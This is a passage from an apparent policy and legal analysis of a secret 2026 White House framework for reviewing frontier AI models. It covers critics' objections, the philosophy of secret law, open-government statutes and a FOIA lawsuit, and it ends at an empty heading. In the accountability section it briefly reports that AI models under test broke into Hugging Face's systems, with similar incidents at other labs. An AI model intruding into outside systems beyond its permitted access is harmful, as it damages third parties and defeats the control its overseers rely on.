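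The groups wanted to see the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They accepted that confidentiality or national security might justify withholding some portions, though they did not suggest which. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* overlooked this concession when it faulted the groups for not engaging with the security argument.

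The signatories agreed that the rules should be published, but critics object to the secrecy for different reasons, which call for different remedies. People worried about safety want outsiders to be able to check the rules. A start-up that officials left out of the meetings might be content with a confidential copy. Opponents of AI regulation want officials to have less discretion, which publishing a vague rule would not achieve.

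### Public accountability

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon after. So people and companies outside the framework already had reason to care whether it worked.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the framework to banking rules in a statement published in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. Carson argued that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation, and that customers need to know their bank must meet strong standards. The comparison supports publishing the framework but not necessarily the result of each review, because American bank regulators publish their capital rules but keep their examination reports on individual banks confidential.

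Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected to both kinds of secrecy. Ibrahim said that without the framework or the government's evaluations, the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" or see who is shaping the process. Officials could answer part of this objection by publishing the framework and a list of participants, but the benchmarks would stay classified under the executive order.

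Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. Publishing the framework would end the secrecy but leave the rules voluntary.

The leaked details suggest what outside experts might find if they had the text. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, not early versions. But the Hugging Face incident began in early May, while OpenAI's agents were evaluating an unreleased model, according to an account of a talk by OpenAI researchers relayed in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). A review that starts shortly before launch could come too late to prevent such an accident.

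Under another leaked provision, the model would spend the 30-day review in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limited access for employees. Nolan took this to mean that the developer's staff could not freely use the model while the government examined it. The summary in Axios does not specify whose employees the limit covers, or whether they could keep using earlier versions. Anyone with the seven-page document could probably settle both points quickly.

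Outsiders have already criticised the part they know best, the exemption for open-weight models. Ten days after it leaked, Mark MacCarthy argued in Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit news site, that the review should cover those models. On the same site, Jake Taylor, who helped to set up CAISI, called for public, standardised testing tools and said trusted, independent tests were worth any risk of helping adversaries. His proposal goes well beyond the coalition's request and directly challenges the security case for secret benchmarks.

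Justin Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press, described both articles in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a statement supporting the lawsuit Protect Democracy filed on September 1. The site's reporters had to rely on officials' descriptions, anonymous sources and inference. When someone refused to answer because the framework was confidential, they had no document to check that against. Hendrix wanted to investigate whether access to the framework had favoured government insiders or benefactors, but did not allege that it had.

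Legislators are mostly outsiders too. The coalition pointed out that Congress was considering its own rules for frontier AI without full access to the administration's. California state senator Josh Becker described a more immediate problem in another statement for the lawsuit, *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Becker, 2026). The state legislature was about to take final votes on SB 813, a bill to create a voluntary system of safety certification, and Becker could not tell whether the bill would complement, duplicate or conflict with the federal framework.

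Some critics overstated their case. Rocco, in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, called the framework the only federal check on AI models before deployment, but CAISI was already testing unreleased models.

### The philosophical objection to secret law

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of why rules should be public. *The Morality of Law* (1964) tells the story of a king called Rex, who tries to make law for his subjects and fails in eight ways. At one point Rex writes a code and decides cases by it, but keeps its contents a state secret. His subjects resent this because they cannot know the rules that will decide their cases. Fuller concluded that a ruler who fails completely to make rules public has no legal system at all, rather than a bad one.

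Fuller thought statutes should be published even though most people will never read them, because a few will and others will follow their example. Publication also lets people criticise a rule, and without it nobody can check whether officials follow their own rules. The last two reasons apply to the AI framework even if hardly anyone outside the industry reads it.

Fuller required a ruler to publicise the rules, or at least make them available to the people who have to follow them. The White House showed the framework to participating developers, so a defender could argue that it has met the weaker version of this requirement. Whether it has depends on whom the rules affect. A bank that wants early access to a covered model submits nothing for review, but officials still decide whether it qualifies, using criteria that the bank may not be able to read.

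Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at Berkeley's law school, wrote *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009) after the discovery of secret Justice Department opinions on interrogation and surveillance. He accepted that governments keep many of their operations secret and that a particular secret law might be legally valid. But he objected to secret law because law helps people understand where they stand in relation to the state, and a law they do not know about cannot do that.

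Kutz's argument covers more people than Fuller's weaker requirement, because people who will never build a model still have an interest in knowing what power officials claim over models. But Kutz was responding to secret opinions about torture and spying. A procedure for testing software and choosing its first users is much less threatening, at least while officials use it only for those purposes.

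### Fair competition

Nolan reported that unnamed smaller and open-source labs feared the framework would push customers towards closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. Some observers thought the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles than the leaders.

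Which effect is larger depends on whether customers treat a government review as a mark of quality, and there is no good evidence yet that they do. The White House has not named the models it reviews, so customers would usually have to rely on the developer's word that a model had been reviewed.

Secrecy may also keep companies out of the review. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that firms officials had not briefed would decline to take part because they knew too little about it. Most small developers probably lose little for now, since sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems were likely to fall outside the framework. The problem is more serious for a company whose next model might be covered. It may have to plan for secure storage, access logs and a month's delay, while its larger competitors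 already know the details.

The most detailed complaint came from a customer rather than a lab. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Rothrock, 2026) described how the June export controls on Anthropic affected Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes drafting software for litigators. Rothrock founded and runs Legion, the customer that sued over the controls and dropped the case when the government lifted them.

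Legion had no warning before Fable 5 disappeared. Two of its engineers were using the model at the time, and Rothrock had four large projects under way. The company tunes its software to each model, so switching sets development back by weeks. Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable; any such product would have gone offline too.

Afterwards, Rothrock had to consider moving part of a small engineering team from new products to backup systems. The value of doing so depended on whether officials might shut off another model without notice. Legion's other developers were all in Canada, so Rothrock also wanted to know whether the framework restricted access by nationality.

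Publishing the framework might not have answered these questions. Legion lost access because of an export-control order, and the framework may not cover emergency shutdowns. Rothrock's complaint about early access is more relevant to the framework's secrecy, because Legion could not find out whether its competitors were among the trusted partners or how to apply to become one.

In *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, Chavez (2026), an investor and founding partner of the San Francisco start-up studio super{set}, described running data companies while Europe and the United States were introducing privacy laws. The laws were demanding, but he could read them and design a business around them. Some of his companies existed because published rules had created problems that customers needed to solve. A secret rule creates no such market, and start-ups seldom have lobbyists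 who can find out what is in it.

Chavez then argued that secret rules discourage investment in new companies. That may be true for some marginal investments, but super{set} was about to finance two AI start-ups and form a third, so the uncertainty had not stopped its own investments. Chavez and Rothrock were also trying to persuade a judge that the records were needed urgently, although neither was paid for the statement.

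Allied governments also have trouble planning, because they do not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners. On August 4, five Democratic senators warned in a letter to the administration that allies might begin to doubt whether American models would be available when they needed them, and that companies and governments might turn to Chinese models instead. The senators noted that the share price of one Chinese lab on a US trade blacklist had roughly doubled after the June 12 order. Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) reproduces the letter.

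A single share price is weak evidence of what customers are doing. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, said companies chose Chinese models mainly because they were cheap and easy to adapt (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). He agreed that erratic American policy made things worse, but added that China was unpredictable too. Beijing might cut off updates to a Chinese model after a company had built its software around it.

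The White House could meet much of the competition complaint without publishing anything, by giving the text to any developer that asked and requiring them to keep it confidential. The Next Web wrote that briefing open-source developers would resolve most of the problem. Sharing the rules privately might satisfy the labs, but it would not help Legion, super{set} or an allied government, because none of them develops frontier models for review.

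### Limited government

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from the Biden administration. The executive order disclaims any licence, but the June action against Anthropic gives the comparison to licensing some factual basis.

At the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that a model review should give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If outsiders do not know who the evaluators are or what they check, they have little reason to trust that opinion. They may suspect that a company passed or failed because of its relationship with the White House.

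Londoño accepted that officials should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he saw no justification for hiding the evaluation criteria or the framework's definitions of a covered model and "state of the art". He also asked whether a lab that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model. A company might well cite the approval in its defence, and the people suing it would then want to know what officials had examined.

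Some on the left also fear favouritism. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* imagined officials naming the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election. Officials could also hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that either has happened.

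Critics have some grounds for distrust. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) cited the administration's past retaliation against AI companies, and a federal judge had found days earlier that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Rothrock questioned whether officials had treated companies equally. While Anthropic's models were unavailable, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although it reportedly had the same capability that had worried officials. Rothrock allowed that the withheld records might show that officials applied fair criteria to everyone, but he could not tell without seeing them.

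Publishing the framework would only partly solve this. If its main terms are as loosely defined as Axios reported, officials would still have plenty of discretion to treat similar companies differently, though outsiders could at least see how much discretion they had.

These critics also disagree about what should replace the current system. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with disclosure and court review. Thierer and Londoño are wary of giving officials that much control. Londoño thought a framework that raised more questions than it answered was worse than none.

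### What the five senators asked for

Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Warner, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff sent the August 4 letter, which put nine sets of questions to three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff, and the heads of the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

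The senators asked basic questions, including what standards officials use to decide that a model is a national security risk, which laws let them restrict it, and who makes the decision. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, how a company could challenge a decision, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. Finally, they asked how officials would avoid cutting off American customers and allies, and whether the restrictions so far might encourage people to adopt Chinese models.

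The senators' seventh set of questions went furthest into the private talks, asking about changes to a model that officials request from a developer, formally or informally, including when they raise the prospect of export controls. The senators asked what legal authority officials have for such requests and how they record them under public-records law. A published framework might not reveal any of this, because an official can ask for a change by telephone.

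The senators argued that Congress should write a public framework into law, and treated the administration's answers as a stopgap. They did not specifically ask for the framework's text. The deadline passed in early September, and no reply appears to be public. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators had written to officials about the industry's influence on the document, which was still unreleased.

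### The reply that a voluntary framework is not law

The best reply to all these critics is that the framework is not law and no company has to submit a model, so only the companies that choose to take part need to read the terms. The administration has not made this argument in full.

The reply seriously weakens the philosophical objection. A developer can legally refuse a review, whereas Rex's subjects could not opt out of his secret code. Governments also routinely sign confidential agreements with companies. If the framework covered only practical matters, such as how to deliver a model securely and who signs the nondisclosure agreement, it would be much like a contract, and outsiders would have little claim to see it.

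But the framework also affects companies that never agreed to it. When officials and a developer choose trusted partners, they give those organisations an early advantage over others. A software company that has to wait has a complaint like that of a firm that loses a government grant and cannot find out the criteria, even though nobody was forced to apply.

The reply also holds only if developers are free to refuse. That has been doubtful for developers of the most capable models since June, when the government showed how serious the consequences of refusing could be. A company can hardly make a voluntary choice about terms it has not seen. If the White House wants more developers to take part, it has a practical reason to let them read the document first.

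Other voluntary AI standards have been public, including the Biden White House's commitments of 2023. Becker offered SB 813 as a more open example, since California publishes each version of a bill and holds hearings in public. Consumer advocates objected to a provision in one version that linked certification to legal liability. Legislators removed it, and the advocates withdrew their opposition. The comparison is imperfect because a legislature has to publish its bills. But the episode shows how people outside the industry can find a problem in a voluntary scheme and get it fixed before anyone signs up.

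A voluntary procedure can also become permanent. Michelle De Mooy, whom Hendrix quoted, warned in Tech Policy Press that a process based on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance". If Congress later copies the framework into law, it will publish rules that a few companies helped write and had already used for months.

The reply would be much stronger if developers chose their own early partners and officials promised not to use export controls against a company just for declining a review. But the order lets the government help choose the partners, and the head of BIS has hinted that such controls remain possible.

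## Which US open-government laws reach these talks

If the framework is not law, as its defenders could argue, several open-government laws may not apply to it. Most of these laws apply only when officials take a formal step, such as issuing a binding rule or setting up a committee, and officials can settle many matters with AI companies without taking such a step. FOIA, by contrast, covers any agency record.

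### Notice and comment

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) does not require notice and comment for a "general statement of policy", in which an agency explains how it plans to use its discretion without binding anyone. The White House could classify the framework this way, since the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement and contains no penalty for staying out.

Courts can reject the government's label, however. In the late 1990s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told thousands of dangerous workplaces that it would inspect them unless they joined a "cooperative" safety programme, which asked for more than the law required. Joining cut the chance of an inspection by 70% to 90%. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the programme was compulsory in practice and struck it down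 because OSHA had not taken public comments.

A developer could argue that export controls now put the same kind of pressure on AI companies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, strengthened that argument when he testified in July about the "tools" the bureau could use. But OSHA had put its threat in the same written directive as the programme, whereas none of the leaked descriptions of the framework mentions export controls. A court might therefore have to infer the threat from one letter and Kessler's testimony.

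Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* pointed out that the order cites no statute, and that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licence without one. Keeping the review voluntary meant that officials did not need new powers from Congress and probably did not need to take public comments.

The APA also exempts rules from public comment to the extent that they involve a military or foreign affairs function. This would probably cover the NSA's classified tests, and perhaps a decision on whether an allied government can be a trusted partner. The exemption is harder to justify for the procedure by which an American bank asks for early access. Some courts require officials to show that public comment would cause real trouble abroad before they can rely on the foreign affairs exemption.

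The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the APA, so Trump did not have to take comments on the order itself. The departments that carry out an order are still agencies. ONCD's status is less certain because it belongs to the Executive Office of the President, and courts often don't count offices there as agencies if they only advise the President. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that ONCD is an agency under FOIA, and notes that ONCD proposed its own FOIA regulations in March 2026.

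The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from most of the APA, including the parts on public comment and court review, which is why the bureau could act against Anthropic by private letter. However, the letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and the same section of the act requires a comment period in the process for identifying such technology. Commerce could point to a November 2018 notice that asked for comments on a long list of technologies, including AI, but it is debatable whether a notice that old can cover Fable 5.

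The Paperwork Reduction Act might apply even to a voluntary scheme, because it covers questions that nobody has to answer. It generally requires an agency to publish a notice and take comments before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. If the framework contains a standard questionnaire for developers, the agencies might have to publish it. They could avoid this by questioning fewer than ten companies or by asking each one different questions. The act also exempts intelligence activities.

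None of this would have opened the August 4 meeting to the public. Agencies may talk privately with companies before they propose a rule, and often do. If the framework had gone through notice and comment, outsiders could have read and responded to a draft, but they would not necessarily have learned what OpenAI told officials beforehand.

### Advisory committees and the Cheney case

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applies when the President or an agency sets up or uses a group to get advice. The government's regulations distinguish a group's collective advice from the advice of individuals attending the same meeting. FACA does not apply if officials ask five companies in turn what each thinks of a draft, but it may apply if they ask the five to agree on a recommendation. Courts also look for an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. FACA does not cover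 a meeting with one company, because one company is not a committee.

The leading precedent began in January 2001, when President George W. Bush set up a group to write a national energy policy, chaired by Vice President Dick Cheney. All its official members worked for the federal government, and FACA exempts groups made up wholly of federal employees. After the group published its report that May, Judicial Watch, a conservative legal organisation, and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, sued to obtain the group's records. They alleged that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were in effect members.

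A 1993 D.C. Circuit ruling on the health care task force led by Hillary Clinton gave the plaintiffs some support. The court had accepted that an outside consultant might become a member of a government group in practice. The trial judge in the energy case allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents about who had done what, and Cheney appealed without handing them over. In 2004 the Supreme Court returned the case to the appeals court and told it to give more weight to the burden on the presidency.

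The full D.C. Circuit ended the case in May 2005, in *In re Cheney*. It held that an outsider counts as a member only if the President has given that person a vote, or a veto where the group decides by consensus. A lobbyist could therefore attend meetings and persuade everyone there without bringing the group under FACA. The government's records and sworn statements listed only officials as members, so the court ordered the judge to dismiss the suits. In 2007, six years after the energy report came out, The Washington Post obtained a list of the group's meetings.

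The August 4 meeting would be a poor case under this precedent. Officials had already completed the framework, and it is unclear whether they wanted feedback, according to a report by The Information summarised in Shopifreaks' *The White House calls OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic staff in Tuesday* (2026). Officials did tell the companies that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Even if the companies gave their views, each was probably speaking for itself.

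The July edits come closer because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly submitted them jointly, which looks like collective advice. A plaintiff could also treat the three companies as the committee, which would avoid the exemption for groups of federal employees and therefore the Cheney test. The plaintiff would then have to prove that officials created or controlled the group. An email from ONCD asking for one combined reply would help a great deal, but if the companies decided among themselves to pool their comments, the claim would probably fail.

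Even if a FACA claim succeeded, the committee could close the parts of its meetings that deal with classified material or trade secrets. The Homeland Security Secretary can also exempt a committee from the act, but has to publish a notice giving its purpose and members. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 opens the meetings of agencies run by a board or commission, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It does not cover ONCD, the Treasury or Commerce, because each has a single head.

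### Lobbying reports

A company must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying by its own staff, according to guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives. Leading developers spend far more. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to CNBC figures cited by Quartz (2026), and OpenAI spent $1.2 million. Meta spent $5.99 million, the most of any technology company, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

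Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on July 20, covers an unusually eventful quarter for the company, which makes it a good test of what these filings contain. It names seven lobbyists and lists 25 topics under its first heading alone. Many are numbered bills, but the entries closest to the company's troubles are vague, such as "Matters related to Export Controls and Distillation". Distillation here means training one model on another's answers. Three of the report's seven headings list contacts with both houses of Congress, the White House Office, Commerce and the Treasury. The other four don't list Commerce or the Treasury.

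The table compares the report with three contacts Anthropic is known to have had that quarter. Bloomberg Law could not establish which officials took part in the third (*Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs*, 2026).

| Contact in 2026 | Known from the press | Shown in Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing on the planned order, May 19 | ONCD hosted Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection AI, according to Reuters | No mention of ONCD or the order |
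| Calls about Fable 5, June 12 | Dario Amodei spoke to senior officials three times | The names of two departments and the White House Office, with no dates; Amodei is not on the list of lobbyists |
| Meeting at Commerce, June 15 | Senior technical staff attended, according to Bloomberg Law | The department's name, with no date, attendees or request |

Nothing in the table shows that Anthropic broke the law. The form has no space for dates, the names of officials or what the company asked for. A company has to list the offices its lobbyists contacted. The law counts an employee as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying. A chief executive or an engineer seldom meets that test, however important their conversations with officials are.

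It is harder to say why ONCD is missing. PolicyRisk's *Definitions* summarises the law as covering everyone in the Executive Office of the President, so ONCD's staff count as officials whom a company can lobby. Anthropic may have sent people who were not lobbyists, or its representatives may only have listened. It could also have treated ONCD as part of the White House Office.

Some communications do not count as lobbying. The U.S. Senate's *Definitions* exempts a simple request for a meeting, anything said while serving on a FACA committee, and written answers to an official who has asked for specific information. Test results that CAISI requests from a developer would probably be exempt. The July edits are less clearly exempt, because proposing new wording for a government policy goes beyond supplying information. A separate exception covers contacts that a company could not report without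 revealing classified information or anything else the law forbids it to disclose.

Lobbyists' reports are also hard to check. Official guidance recommends that lobbyists keep documents to support what they file, but they do not have to, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

The filings are better at showing trends. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That quarter included the July edits and the August 4 meeting, but the totals don't show how much of the spending related to the framework.

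### Congressional oversight

Congressional committees can investigate anything on which Congress might legislate, even if the government has not issued a rule, set up a committee of advisers or made a final decision. In principle that covers every meeting described so far, including a telephone call to one company. But a committee's majority usually decides whether to issue a subpoena, and Republicans controlled both chambers throughout the talks.

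The five senators who wrote to the administration in August were all Democrats, so they could not compel a response. The Center for American Progress called on Congress to hold hearings, as soon as the August recess ended, on the Anthropic controls and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. It suggested that the next Congress should hold them if this one would not.

The minority can also use a 1928 law that lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five members of its Senate counterpart, request information from an agency without the chair's consent. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let House Democrats sue under this law. They later dropped the case and the Supreme Court vacated the ruling, so it is uncertain whether a court would enforce such a request.

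Congress's auditors at GAO also failed in court when they sued Cheney in 2002 for the names of the people his energy group had met. A federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that the head of GAO had no standing to bring it, and GAO did not appeal.

Officials sometimes prefer to brief legislators in private. This can improve oversight, because legislators with the right access can ask about the test tasks themselves, but it does less to inform the public. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not explain why. The public found out two years later, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

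The framework should be easier to discuss than the surveillance programme was, because a White House official described it as unclassified. A legislator who received the text could probably publish it, unless officials later classified it or the legislator had promised not to. Protect Democracy said in September that Congress had not seen the rules.

The choice of agency also affects oversight. The intelligence committees, which oversee much of the NSA's work, often meet in private. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill on the subject, argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be "seen and questioned".

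### Court review

Someone who sues under the APA generally needs to challenge a final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the action must complete the agency's decision-making and affect someone's legal rights or duties. The August 4 meeting decided nothing, so it doesn't qualify. The framework is complete, but the government would argue that a voluntary document changes nobody's rights. The NSA's designation of a model, or a refusal to clear a trusted partner, would be a better target, but the plaintiff would have to know about it because, as Protect Democracy put it, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify."

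The plaintiff also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. A developer would have the clearest injury if officials had held back its model, but it has good reasons not to antagonise the government. A software company denied early access could point to the advantage its competitors had gained. But because officials and the developer choose partners together, the company would have to show that it was officials who had turned it down.

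A smaller developer left out of the August meeting has a weaker claim, because courts treat a lack of information as an injury only if a statute gives the plaintiff a right to that information. FACA can provide that right. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court accepted that people refused a committee's records had standing, though it decided that FACA did not cover that committee.

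Informal government pressure is also hard to challenge in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users who said that officials had pushed platforms to suppress their posts. The platforms had their own reasons to remove material, and the users could not show that government pressure was likely to harm them in the future. A customer kept out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have had better evidence, because OpenAI said publicly that it had limited access at the government's request. But the preview lasted 13 days, much less than a lawsuit normally takes.

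Export-control orders are even harder to challenge because Congress exempted them from ordinary APA review. A plaintiff can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes far beyond what the statute allows. The second argument rarely works, and the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in 2025.

Legion LegalTech's suit over Fable 5 ended before it got that far. Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if disputes of that kind always end too quickly for a ruling. To qualify, Legion would have had to show that the government was likely to cut off its access again.

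### Securities filings

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its main risks, including the material effects of government regulation. Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Losing its newest product for more than two weeks would surely be material to Anthropic. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) at the time.

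Securities law was little help to investors that month, however, because it allows companies to submit draft registration statements confidentially. Anthropic (2026) had submitted its draft, which contains the prospectus, to the SEC on June 1, eleven days before the export controls. The public therefore had no prospectus to read during the dispute, though Anthropic had to publish one before its shares went on sale in November.

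Anthropic's disclosure duties are stronger now that it is a public company. It must file quarterly and annual reports and disclose certain important events within four business days, including major agreements outside its ordinary business. If it made another set of promises to Commerce like those of June 30, it might have to disclose them quickly, depending on whether they amounted to an enforceable agreement and how much they mattered to the business.

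Companies do not have to publish everything that investors would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule by staying silent, though it can by telling a misleading half-truth. A company could therefore warn investors that officials might delay a model's release, but leave out its last conversation with those officials. The SEC also keeps classified information out of filings and lets companies black out some commercially sensitive contract terms.

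Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia are public companies, but a month's delay to one model might be too small a part of their business for them to have to report it. A developer that has not registered to sell shares publicly has no comparable reporting duties.

The SEC keeps its correspondence with companies about a draft prospectus confidential for a limited time. Its staff send a company questions about the draft, and the company replies in writing. The SEC normally publishes both sides of the exchange, with confidential passages removed, no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The letters may show whether SEC staff asked for a fuller account of the company's dealings with the government.

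### What each check covers

| Check | Trigger | What it can reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment | An agency issues a binding rule | The draft, the public's comments and the agency's answers | Voluntary policies, presidential orders, military and foreign affairs functions, and most export controls |
| FACA | The government sets up or uses a group for collective advice | Members, meetings, minutes and papers | One-company meetings, individual advice, and outsiders without a vote or veto |
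| Lobbying reports | A company's lobbying costs pass a quarterly threshold | Spending, topics, lobbyists and offices contacted | Dates, officials' names, requests, and most contacts by executives or engineers |
| Congressional oversight | A committee or member decides to ask | Potentially anything, including testimony and internal records | The minority usually cannot compel answers, and briefings may be secret |
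| Court review | A plaintiff with standing challenges a final decision | The government's reasons and the record behind them | Informal requests, unknown decisions, short restrictions, and most export-control orders |
| Securities filings | A company offers shares to the public or has already done so | Material risks, events and agreements | Companies that have not registered, classified details, and dealings too small to matter to investors |

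## What the records lawsuit and press reports reveal

FOIA applies to the framework whether or not it counts as a rule, and Protect Democracy requested the text three days after the August 4 meeting. The government has released nothing, but it had to list what it was withholding to justify its refusal. That list is the best documentary evidence so far of how the review works. Most other details come from unnamed people quoted in the press.

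### From the first requests to the refusal

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical records requests to ONCD, BIS, the Treasury and the White House science office. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers records of the framework's text and legal authority, and of the companies taking part or considered for it. It also covers the equivalent records for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

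The group also asked the agencies to expedite its requests. FOIA allows this when the requester mainly works to inform the public and can show that the matter is urgent. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than the usual 20 working days because of limited resources. That is plausible for a small office whose *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) mentions one full-time contract lawyer who specialised in FOIA. BIS and the Treasury did not acknowledge the requests within the ten days allowed for a decision on urgency, and the science office said its copy had to be delivered another way.

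Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on September 1, in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* (No. 26-3064), and asked the federal district court in Washington for a preliminary injunction. The agencies' normal deadline to respond to the records request was still three days away, but a requester can challenge a refusal to expedite without waiting for that deadline. Protect Democracy proposed an order that would have required the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and, by September 30, to release the records and justify anything they withheld.

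Protect Democracy conceded in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that such injunctions are uncommon. But it cited cases in which judges had set deadlines because the records would soon be of little use, including one about the census and another about warrantless wiretapping while Congress was holding hearings on it. It argued that the framework was similar because developers released new models every few weeks, each under rules that outsiders could not read in time. The group also told the court that it did not want classified information, and it expressly excluded the benchmarks and thresholds.

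On September 15 the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request, according to Bot Mutiny. It now wanted four things:

- the framework's text;
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE;
- the documents identifying the trusted partners;
- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes.

This was a significant concession, because the group no longer asked which developers were taking part. It had never asked for the draft that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google edited in July, or for their edits, so the absence of both from the government's list doesn't show whether ONCD kept them.

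ONCD answered for all four agencies on October 30 and withheld every page. The Information reported that it did so despite the September agreement. But the refusal may not have broken the agreement, because an agency that agrees to process a request does not normally give up its right to claim exemptions. Protect Democracy posted the letter and the Vaughn index on its website. As of early December, no court ruling on the exemptions or the injunction appears to be public.

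### What the index shows

The index describes 30 records totalling 60 pages.

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying cleared trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

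The messages average less than two pages each, so most are probably short notices with a list of names. All are emails except one letter from the Commerce Department. That letter could be the one Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent on June 26 to let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, since the date and subject fit. According to Hendrix, the annex listed about 100 organisations.

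The earliest message is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6. The index describes partners as "cleared", which supports Axios' report that officials approved each company in that preview. But the index does not name the labs, so the June 25 message may have been about another company's model.

Officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework, which suggests that they worked out the practice first and then wrote the procedure to fit it. This does not show that they broke their own rules, since the June 2 order had already introduced trusted partners. The index also describes the partners as having access to a "covered model". Either the NSA had already designated a model by late June, even though the classified tests were not due until August, or whoever compiled the index in October applied the term to earlier messages.

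The government listed the May 24 draft order in answer to Protect Democracy's question about what law the two programmes rested on. According to Bot Mutiny, the index describes the draft as containing a discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. The government listed no separate legal opinion. One may exist at the Justice Department, which Protect Democracy did not sue, or ONCD may have thought a voluntary programme needed no statute.

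The draft could also help date a policy change by showing whether, three days after the cancelled ceremony, officials had already cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

The list does not describe any record as setting out GOLD EAGLE's terms, although the Treasury runs the clearinghouse and the letter was also written on its behalf. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the agencies may have searched too narrowly. Protect Democracy could challenge the search separately from the exemptions.

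### How a judge would decide

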